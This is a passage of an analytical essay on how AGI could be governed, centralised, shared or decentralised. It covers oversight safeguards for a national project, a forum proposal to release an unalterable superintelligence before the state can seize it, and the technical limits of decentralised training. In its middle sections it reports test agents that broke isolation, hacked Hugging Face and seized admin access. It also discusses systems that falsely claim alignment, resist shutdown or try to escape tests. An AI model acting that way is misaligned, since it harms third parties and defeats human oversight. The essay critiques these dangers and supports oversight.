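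The same dangers exist in a private laboratory, where executives could be the plotters. A merger with the government would put the most capable AI and the armed forces under the same few leaders. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and clear rules on how governments may use AI. They also want developers to share their best systems with several institutions, and governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. A government with only one national project would have no such suppliers.

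Sharing access to AI also carries risks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a later essay about a frontier model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such capabilities spread quickly between developers and eventually reach open models. Smaller groups could then attack important computer systems at a politically critical moment. Wider access therefore makes it harder for insiders to monopolise AI but lets more outsiders cause chaos. Sharing the best systems with courts, legislatures and independent auditors avoids most of that problem because it doesn't require public release.

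A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people plotting a coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and could hardly ask other people to supervise it. If that is right, protections against coups also reduce the risk from misalignment.

### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asked how to make a centralised project less dangerous if it went ahead, and proposed seven safeguards:

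| Safeguard | How it would work | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Regular reports, urgent alerts and a protected way to dissent | Leaders hear about a danger too late, or staff are afraid to mention it |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run briefly | A dangerous run continues while someone seeks permission to stop it |
| Board | Independent experts must approve major training runs and internal uses | Leaders overrule or ignore technical advice |
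| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the remaining risk | The people who manage the risks understate them |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and prepare for theft, threats or an internal power grab | Leaders have to improvise in a crisis |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check that other countries are obeying a treaty | Rivals want to stop racing but cannot trust each other |
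| Plan for automated research | The board limits what AI researchers may do, with more oversight as they speed up | AI research outruns human supervision |

The pause rule is based on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its test environment would contact a duty officer, who would halt the run at once. The officer would have no contact with the model, so that it could not talk them out of halting the run. The engineer would have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. A foreign agent could abuse this power to waste time, but could not stop the project for long without convincing somebody else.

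Hastings-Woodhouse cited CRITIC as a model for urgent alerts. The US government set up the system in 1959 to send warnings to the president, and in its first year it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

The board would have the most power. Hastings-Woodhouse modelled its membership partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That body can only make recommendations, but Congress would give the AGI board a legal veto. Before a model moved from one stage to the next, its developers would have to give the board a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

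Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to make that argument for systems much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. Her rules would then be hardest to enforce, because the board would be telling a president to wait while intelligence agencies reported that China was catching up. A merged American project would at least remove one excuse for carrying on, since it would have no domestic rival. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it.

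These safeguards deal mostly with accidents. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe but leave decisions about its strategic use to others. A president could still use a model that had passed every test to spy on the opposition. Hastings-Woodhouse treated the concentration of power as a serious problem beyond the scope of her study.

Harris and Harris would require several people to approve major decisions, stop anyone from using a highly persuasive model alone, and let overseers talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on the project's leaders. Forethought would also reduce the power that the project could abuse. The project could train and test the basic models, then pass slightly weaker ones to private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. These measures would have to be in place before the project had a superintelligence, because its leaders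 might be able to resist new rules afterwards.

### Joint projects and open investment

Several countries could share control instead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to develop superintelligence with close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. His model was the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would give up their own projects in return for peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence.

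China would have to trust that promise from a position of weakness, much as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch plan. The Harrises reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They thought cooperation might become possible with chips whose use could be verified, or that inspectors could switch off remotely, but these were years away. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project is meant to speed up work on such chips, and its researchers could collaborate with other countries because they would not need access to the secret models.

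In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, tentatively judged an international project both feasible and desirable. He drafted a plain-English treaty to show how one might work, but admitted that the details were almost certainly wrong. The proposal is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought describes most of the work in the series as part of a line of research it does not currently plan to continue.

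In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed the Open Global Investment model, in which one or more private companies would develop AGI under government safety rules and people anywhere in the world could buy their shares. Stronger rules on corporate governance would protect foreign investors. Bostrom compared the model with a Manhattan Project, with a research body owned by many governments like the physics laboratory CERN, and with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which the United States at first held a majority stake. He thought open investment was far from perfect but had advantages over these alternatives, especially if AGI came soon, because companies, shares and investment law already exist.

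Open investment could also make sabotage less attractive. A Chinese pension fund with a large stake in an American developer would lose money if somebody bombed the developer's data centres. But a government that feared for its survival might accept that loss. People without savings would get nothing unless their governments bought shares for them. Shareholders would also have little influence over a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

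The model also depends on the country where the developer is based. If that country's government seized the company, foreign shareholders might have a claim to compensation, but they could not stop the government from taking the weights.

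## The proposal to release a superintelligence before the state can take it

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI, proposed that OpenAI should spread a superintelligence across the world's computers before the US government could seize it. The proposal is only a few sentences long, but parts of it resemble longer arguments by Ben Goertzel and Vitalik Buterin, two well-known advocates of decentralised technology.

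### The LessWrong exchange

The exchange began under *China-AI forecasts* (Barnard, 2024), posted on 26 February. The post argued that China was very unlikely to seriously challenge American AI companies unless it strengthened the rule of law. A later post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, listed this as a bad prediction.

Some commenters doubted the forecast at the time. One expected China to have its own AGI within about a year of the first American one, even without stealing the weights. This led to the suggestion that the United States could delay China indefinitely by using a trusted AGI to sabotage Chinese chips, software and research. A sceptic predicted that the Americans would talk themselves into trusting their system because they thought they had no time left, and that the United States, not China, would end human civilisation. A more optimistic commenter replied that people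 could probably monitor such work, and that it might not need an especially dangerous AI.

Another comment called this plan an "offensive pivotal act" by the government and suggested a defensive one by OpenAI. Before the government arrived, OpenAI would tell its superintelligence to redesign itself to run on any data centre or consumer device and make itself impossible to fork, hack or alter. The system would then earn money from harmless work and pay the people who hosted it. It might, for example, offer to fix 30,000 vulnerabilities it had found in a company's electricity grid for a fee. Because the work would pay well, computer owners would give the system more and more machines, perhaps taking them from rival AI projects. The world's defences would improve before a less careful project could attack.

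A reply in the comments under *China-AI forecasts* objected that there is nothing defensive about putting a highly autonomous superintelligence into the world, and that if it is untrustworthy, "that's game over for everyone". The proposer answered that the system's alignment would be so deeply built in that nobody could undo it, so nobody could use it for offence. To achieve this, the proposer suggested they "ask the ASI [artificial superintelligence] to figure it out", and said OpenAI should then release it before the US National Security Agency "kicks in the door and seizes it".

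*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* argues that a superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, even if researchers had solved alignment. This fear, which motivates the proposal, is worth taking seriously. The paper's author would still rather pause frontier development than release anything.

### Alignment that nobody can undo

Asking a superintelligence to make its own alignment permanent works only if it is already aligned, because an untrustworthy system could falsely report that it had done so and wait to be released. OpenAI would need an independent way to determine whether the system was trustworthy before releasing it.

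The released system's mistakes would also be permanent, because it would have made itself impossible to alter. The proposer wanted it to follow something like the Non-Aggression Principle, a libertarian rule against being the first to use force. Suppose the system sees a hospital's computers spreading a destructive virus to other hospitals. Under this rule, it's unclear whether disconnecting the first hospital is defence or aggression. If a model that runs on its developer's servers gets such a case wrong, the developer can retrain it, but nobody could retrain the released system.

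Events in 2026 give little reason to think that developers can meet this standard. The OpenAI agents that built an unauthorised message board during tests also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's governance, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police.

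Anthropic also disclosed that some of its own advanced models had gone rogue, Axios reported in August. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Common Dreams, said that "no one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm".

These agents were well short of superintelligence, and their behaviour doesn't prove that a later system would behave as badly. But OpenAI had trained them and was running the test, and it still missed what they were doing. A system on thousands of strangers' machines would be harder for OpenAI to watch, and the company could not shut it down after noticing a problem.

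OpenAI's stated policy has since moved away from any such proposal. The company says it will work for international standards on preserving human control and on deciding when AI development should slow or stop. It also cites its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence.

### Forks and stripped safeguards

The proposal also assumes that nobody can make a harmful copy, but ordinary open-weight release does not prevent this. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, says that anyone can download such a model, train away its safety conditioning and run the result. He offers no measurements, but he is one of the best-known supporters of decentralised AI and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly in *AI #179 Part 2*, where one section is headed "Open Weights Frontier Models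 Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained without material on biological threats were far harder to teach this material later than models with conventional safeguards. However, they could still use such material when it was in a prompt. The method is also little help with a superintelligence that could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

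Two of the proposal's requirements also conflict. If the whole system can run on a consumer device, the device's owner has all the weights and can try to alter them. If each device holds only a fragment, copying is harder, but the system then depends on a network of hosts staying connected. It is also unclear whether such a network could run a frontier model. The largest successful decentralised *training* run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

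### Goertzel's case for a decentralised network

Goertzel has worked on AGI for decades and is building a system called Hyperon, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning and is meant to run on a blockchain network that nobody owns. He acknowledges that this gives him a stake in the argument.

He thinks AI companies are wrong to treat safety as a choice between fast and slow, or between one country and another. He also thinks that full agreement between human and machine values is unnecessary. An AI could have strange tastes and aims and still never do people serious harm, while plenty of humans with ordinary human values have caused enormous destruction. In his view, whether decentralisation helps to avoid catastrophe depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

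| Hinge | Question | Goertzel's answer for his own system |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can watch? | No, scattered ordinary machines will do |
| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing? | Yes, they can read its chains of reasoning |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but readable changes are safer at any speed |
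| Forkability | Can someone leave with a working copy? | They can copy the code but not the live network |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of breakaway groups? | Yes, because it improves as more people join |
| Offence and defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders? | Many defenders can respond quickly, though a released virus can't be recalled |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | Shared rules should limit them, but rich participants might capture the system |

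Observability is the most attractive part of this case, since researchers still struggle to infer a neural network's goals. The chokepoint argument is weaker. Goertzel says nobody could enforce a pause once AGI runs on scattered machines, so the only choice left is which decentralised design to use. But AGI doesn't yet run that way, and his own project is meant to bring that about. Governments that want to keep the option of a pause could reasonably treat his argument as a reason to discourage such projects.

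Goertzel takes up the problem of forks in a second essay, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. He wants the network's most dangerous abilities to exist only while many machines are working together. He would protect the controller, which chooses the next step of reasoning from a huge number of possible ones. Hyperon would learn to make these choices from experience in many fields, and a copy that had learned from only one would reason less well.

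The network would use secret-sharing to stop anyone from stealing the controller. For example, a computer could split the number 12 into 5, −20 and 27 and give each to a different machine. If the shares are chosen randomly, no single machine can work out the total. A related technique, multiparty computation, lets the machines calculate with their shares without showing them to each other. The network would reveal only the controller's next action, and no machine would hold the whole controller in readable form. Because multiparty computation takes a lot of computing power, most of the reasoning would be done with ordinary computation.

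Goertzel states the aim as an inequality, *F* < θ. *F* is the most dangerous capability that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could extract from the network, and θ is the capability at which a detached copy could cause a catastrophe. By his account, the network is safe from forks if the inequality holds, however capable the whole network is. He gives no figure for either quantity and says he is only getting started on the mathematics.

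He acknowledges that an authorised group of hosts could still use the network for harm. An attacker could collect enough of its answers to train an imitation, or create enough fake participants to form a majority. One carelessly kept log file could expose the controller. The protection would be weakest at the beginning, before the network had built up much shared experience.

That last weakness is a particular problem for the LessWrong proposal, because a developer racing to avoid a seizure would be launching a new network. The network's main opponent would also be a government, and Goertzel accepts that a determined state might rebuild much of the network's advantage outside it. His technique also does not protect today's frontier models, whose abilities are stored in a file of weights. And his network would keep human review and ways to revoke permissions, whereas the LessWrong system is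 meant to be impossible for anyone to change. His argument better supports building a governed network slowly than releasing a finished superintelligence quickly.

### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues more broadly for technology that protects people without putting anyone in charge of them. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that developers should speed up technology in general, but favour the kinds that make defence easier than attack. The idea has attracted some practical support from Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, which launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology, as 80,000 Hours reported.

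He applied the idea to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. He thought the scenario gave attackers great new powers while leaving defenders much as they are now. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters to protect against an engineered disease. He wanted defenders mostly to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because a central authority strong enough to stop every attacker would itself be dangerous, and a powerful AI could take over its machinery.

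Readers of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, questioned whether anyone would build the defences in time. One pointed out that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in protection against the next outbreak. Buterin's argument requires at least one capable AI independent of the attacker, but another critic objected elsewhere that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied, so they could withhold the defences or build them badly.

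Under the LessWrong proposal, the released system is meant to draw computers away from rival projects, which would weaken the second-strongest AI that Buterin relies on. If the released system turned out to be hostile, there might be no AI of similar strength left to defend against it.

It is also hard to see how the system could be both pivotal and purely defensive. Patching electricity grids would not stop a reckless group from building its own superintelligence. To stop such a group, the released system would have to interfere with the group's computers, money or staff, and the proposer criticised the government's plan for the same thing.

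Cyber defence requires dangerous knowledge, because a system that can find 30,000 vulnerabilities in a grid can usually help someone exploit them. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cyber capability, the first model to receive that rating, and says that such models need stronger safeguards during development and before release. Goertzel says of OpenAI's plans to favour defence that the people who deploy a system decide what it is for.

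### Consent and the law

Paying hosts would secure their agreement only to the use of their own machines. Most of them could not inspect the system or judge whether it was safe, and some would agree simply because they needed the money. Everyone else would bear the risk without being asked. The proposal is meant to prevent a small group from holding too much power, but it would have a few executives at one company make a permanent decision for the whole world.

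The grid operator in the proposer's example might not feel free to refuse either. A message from an unknown AI that has found 30,000 ways into a power network and is requesting a fee looks a lot like a threat, even if the AI means well. If the AI probed the network without permission, it may already have broken laws against computer intrusion.

A release made specifically to defeat a lawful seizure could be a crime, although the critic in the exchange guessed that the proposal's appeal was that it broke no current law. The system's earnings are another difficulty, because the law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can own money or sign contracts. A court could order a company holding the money for the system to freeze the account, but if no person or company held it, victims of the system's mistakes would have nobody to sue.

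Governments would be unlikely to wait for courts to settle these questions. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the dangerous behaviour seen so far has come from closed models inside laboratories. He thinks it would be tempting but dishonest to use this as an argument for wide release, because malicious users and less secure developers would eventually do much worse with similar models. He expects that "government simply will not tolerate this future". A leaked plan could also bring the seizure forward, as with other pivotal acts.

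### No off switch

A host could always unplug its own machine, but the system would keep running on other machines. Stopping it completely would mean persuading or forcing hosts in many countries to give up income at about the same time. A superintelligence that did not want to be stopped could also pay them more, or warn them that their electricity grids would lose protection.

Other plans for spreading the benefits of AI try to avoid this problem. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now propose a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes the agreement as a way to spread the technology's power widely while keeping the process reversible.

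Bitcoinist reported that Buterin, one of the leading advocates of decentralisation, has also proposed a global "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The pause would apply to industrial-scale hardware, so a superintelligence that could run on home computers might keep running. The LessWrong proposal could therefore defeat the safeguard Buterin favours.

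Seizure, like release, may be irreversible. Officials who have copied a model's weights can keep them whatever a court rules, and a government with a superintelligence might never have to face a fair election again. This is the best argument for release, because it means the choice is between two risks, either of which could be permanent.

### An illustration of when release would be better

A simple calculation shows how the comparison depends on trust in the system. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that the only choices are to release the superintelligence or to let the state take it, and that every disaster is equally bad. Four probabilities matter:

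- *p* is the chance that the system is trustworthy.
- *c* is the chance that whoever holds an untrustworthy system corrects it before it causes a disaster.
- *s* is the chance that the state disastrously misuses a trustworthy system.
- *m* is the chance that somebody disastrously misuses a trustworthy system after its release, for example through an altered copy.

If the state takes the system, the chance of disaster is *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). If the developer releases it, nobody can correct a flaw, so the chance is *pm* + (1 − *p*). Release is better when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

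*p*(*s* − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*c*

The left side is the misuse that release avoids. The right side is the chance of correcting a bad system, which release gives up. If *c* is 0.5, the state has to be more likely than the public to misuse the system by at least these margins:

| Chance that the system is trustworthy (*p*) | *s* − *m* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
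| 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the chance of misuse is 20 per cent under state control and 10 per cent after release. When *p* is 0.9, the total risk is 23 per cent with the state and 19 per cent after release, so release is slightly better. When *p* is 0.5, the total risk rises to 35 per cent with the state and 55 per cent after release. If *p* is one third or less, release can't be better even if the state is certain to misuse the system.

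Someone who thinks the state would never correct a flaw, perhaps because it is racing China, would set *c* close to zero. Release is then better whenever *s* is greater than *m*. But *m* could easily be larger than *s* if people strip the system's safeguards, which would make release worse at any value of *p*. The assumption of equal losses may also favour release, because a dictatorship might eventually fall but extinction is permanent. If a disaster caused by an untrustworthy system is twice as bad as one caused by misuse, the required margin at *p* = 0.9 doubles to about 0.11.

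Harris and Harris collected estimates of the probability of losing control, typically 10 to 80 per cent. Read loosely as 1 − *p*, these give values of *p* from 0.9 down to 0.2. A developer facing a tyrannical government might have a reasonable case for release if *p* is near 0.9, but not over most of the range. Rushing to release before a seizure would also leave less time for the tests that could justify a higher estimate of *p*.

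A developer with convincing evidence that its system was trustworthy could also do better than either choice in the illustration by sharing access with several institutions, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This would reduce *s* while keeping the chance to correct a mistake.

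## Whether a frontier model can be run and trained without a central host

Anyone who wants to put a superintelligence beyond a government's reach needs to run it, and eventually improve it, on other people's computers. Both are possible today on a modest scale. Volunteers have run a model with 176 billion weights across scattered machines, and in 2026 a network of strangers finished training a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. Doing the same with a frontier model would be much harder. For now, decentralisation mostly means open-weight release, which is simpler.

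### Running one model on many machines

Accelerators, the chips that run AI models, work quickly only on weights in their own memory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, so they would need at least 19 accelerators of a common type with 80 gigabytes each, or more than 60 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. In practice the model would need more, because each conversation also takes up memory.

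A network of hosts usually divides a model by its layers. The first host runs the first few layers and sends the result to the second host, which runs the next few layers, and so on. The last host produces a token and sends it back to the first, which can't start on the next token until it arrives.

These messages are small, so distance slows them much more than their size does. If a model represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, a message is about 16 kilobytes, and a 100-megabit line carries it in a little over a millisecond. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts delays at a few microseconds inside a data centre and tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet. If 20 hosts work in sequence with 50 milliseconds between them, each token takes at least a second, and an answer that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about five and a half hours. Faster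 lines would not help much, because light needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Using hosts in the same city could cut each delay to a few milliseconds, but a single police force could then reach all of them.

Serving many users at once makes much better use of the hosts. Suppose each host needs 10 milliseconds to do its part, and a token takes 1.2 seconds to pass through all of them. With one user, each host sits idle more than 99 per cent of the time. With 120 users taking turns, every host is always busy and the network produces 100 tokens a second, though each user still gets less than one. A small model can also predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single pass, which speeds up generation when the predictions are right.

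Petals, released in 2022, was the best-known early network of this kind. Volunteers each hosted some of the layers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, and a user got about one token a second. More recent software makes it easier for people to pool their machines. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that can run a model on the user's own machine, send the request to another, or split the model across several.

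Hosts who are strangers might also return wrong results to save electricity or to steer the model's answers. Another host can check a result by repeating the work, but that doubles the computation. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, lists saboteurs, free riders and coordination without a central coordinator among the unsolved problems.

### Why training needs more bandwidth

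The simplest way to split training across sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each step, the sites combine their changes so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per change, each site has to send 2 terabytes per step. That takes about 44 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second line, and training takes many thousands of steps.

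DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 steps to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that exchanging the updates at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take around 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic:

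1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for up to 500 steps.
3. The sites send each other the total change they have made.
4. They average these changes, update the shared model and start again.

When sites exchange data every 500 training steps instead of every step, they send a five-hundredth as much, and the original experiments found only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight hurts the model about as much as removing a third of its training computation. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a central run, but warns that the method is naive.

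Sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096, sent only the 64 largest in each block, and rounded each of those to 2 bits. Each change sent also needs 12 bits to record its position. A site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round. This scheme would shrink the trillion-weight update from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit line could upload in 36 minutes. Every site would still have to download the other sites' updates.

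Most home computers can't run DiLoCo, because each site needs enough memory for the whole model and the working data of training. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, instead divides the model by layers, so participants can use gaming graphics cards and none of them has all the weights. But hosts must then pass results to each other for every batch of text, rather than every few hundred steps as in DiLoCo. Pluralis makes this practical by compressing the messages to about a hundredth of their size.

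### What the networks have trained

Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of text. Up to 14 approved sites took part. Each trained for about 38 minutes, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates with the others.

Nous Research, another start-up, then used its Psyche network to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called this the largest distributed pre-training run ever. But when Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, it got 24.2 per cent right, which is no better than guessing. Nous said it would move "from provability to performance", and later used Psyche to train Hermes 4.3, which has 36 billion weights. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous also offers a centrally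 trained version, so outsiders can compare the two.

Covenant-72B, which a group called Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is the strongest result so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants did, with no more than 20 contributing at a time. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as much text. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

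| Training run | Weights | Tokens of text | Participants | Efficiency | MMLU, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 82% of time spent training | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites only | No comparable figure | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 94.5% of time spent training | 67.1 |
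| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines | 63% of a central cluster's output per unit of computing power | No comparable figure |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta alone | Central | 65.6 |

The efficiency figures are not directly comparable. A site can spend 94.5 per cent of its time training and still make less progress per step than a central cluster would, because its copy of the model diverges from the others between exchanges.

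Covenant AI also made some progress against cheating. A validator tested a sample of the updates to see whether each one improved the model on the text assigned to the participant who sent it. If an update helped more with random text than with the assigned text, the participant had probably copied somebody else's work, so they got a negative score.

The network was still less independent than "anyone can join" suggests. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which meant a data-centre server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Participants exchanged updates through storage owned by one American company, Cloudflare. The project also depended on a small team, Covenant AI. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the team had left Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that rewarded the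 participants. The part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B was by then planning a model with a trillion weights. In August it finished a 70-day competition in which participants took turns to improve a shared model. The winning model had 10 billion weights, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

Pluralis-8B used much more ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model was nearly as good as one trained centrally. However, a single program, the Authorizer, decided which machines could join. If a government had shut it down, the network could not have replaced the 15 or so machines that left each day. Pluralis's servers also saved the run's progress. If they saved every slice of the model, Pluralis had all the weights even though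 no other participant did.

### How far the networks are from the frontier

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 12 times as many. Epoch's more speculative estimates for two models from the summer of 2025 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, about 140 times Covenant-72B's total, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about 1,000 times.

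The comparison with Kimi K2.5 is the most favourable to decentralised training. A network 12 times larger than Covenant's, or one that ran longer, could in principle have trained a model of that size. It would also have needed Moonshot's data and methods, and the model would have been out of date soon after completion.

Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that decentralised training faces "no core technical blocker". Epoch AI mostly agrees about bandwidth. It expects that developers could train much larger models by combining existing methods, although nobody has tested all of them together at scale. Epoch is less sure that anyone could gather enough computers. In December 2025 the largest active decentralised network performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, while a leading data centre could perform around 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times as many.

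Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, against five-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, and looked at two older networks to judge how large they could get:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the original GPT-4.
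- **Bitcoin** miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Epoch AI concluded that the largest decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but would probably not reach the frontier this decade.

The upper figure looks optimistic for a network that gives its model away. Bitcoin miners bought $30 billion of equipment because mining earns them something they can sell. Anyone can use a published model without paying the people who trained it. Pluralis addresses this by keeping the weights inside the network and charging for access. That might pay for the hardware, but it would make the network more like a company with many owners.

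Improving an existing model is much easier than training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which scattered machines can do with slightly old weights while they wait for the next version. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a 32-billion-weight model. For INTELLECT-3, a larger project, the company went back to a central cluster. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports a method for adapting open-weight models over slow links between consumer cards. The method matched the quality of uncompressed training and processed more than 40 times as much text in the same time.

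A decentralised group would therefore do better to start with somebody else's published model than to train its own.

### How far published models lag behind

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they are a few months behind the best proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a proprietary model first reached its score on a general index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

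Other measures give longer gaps:

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Offensive hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
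| The same | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models* suggests that open models do better on questions their developers could see in advance. If so, the three-month figure probably understates how far behind open models are.

It is not clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that it had widened slightly since October 2025. On hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven by July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

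All these figures compare open models with those that companies have already released. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer, and outsiders can't measure it. Publishing models also doesn't help anyone get a superintelligence before a developer has one. At most, it gives everyone else a similar system some months later, if developers abroad are still publishing by then. Those months could be decisive if the leading developer's AI is already speeding up research.

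### What a government could still reach

A government that wanted to stop a published model would have to find every copy. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other. Closing one website would not remove the copies on other people's drives. But a file disappears from the network if everyone stops sharing it, so the project goes too far when it promises that nobody can take the files down.

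A network that keeps running or training a model is easier to disrupt, because it needs working machines and connections all the time.

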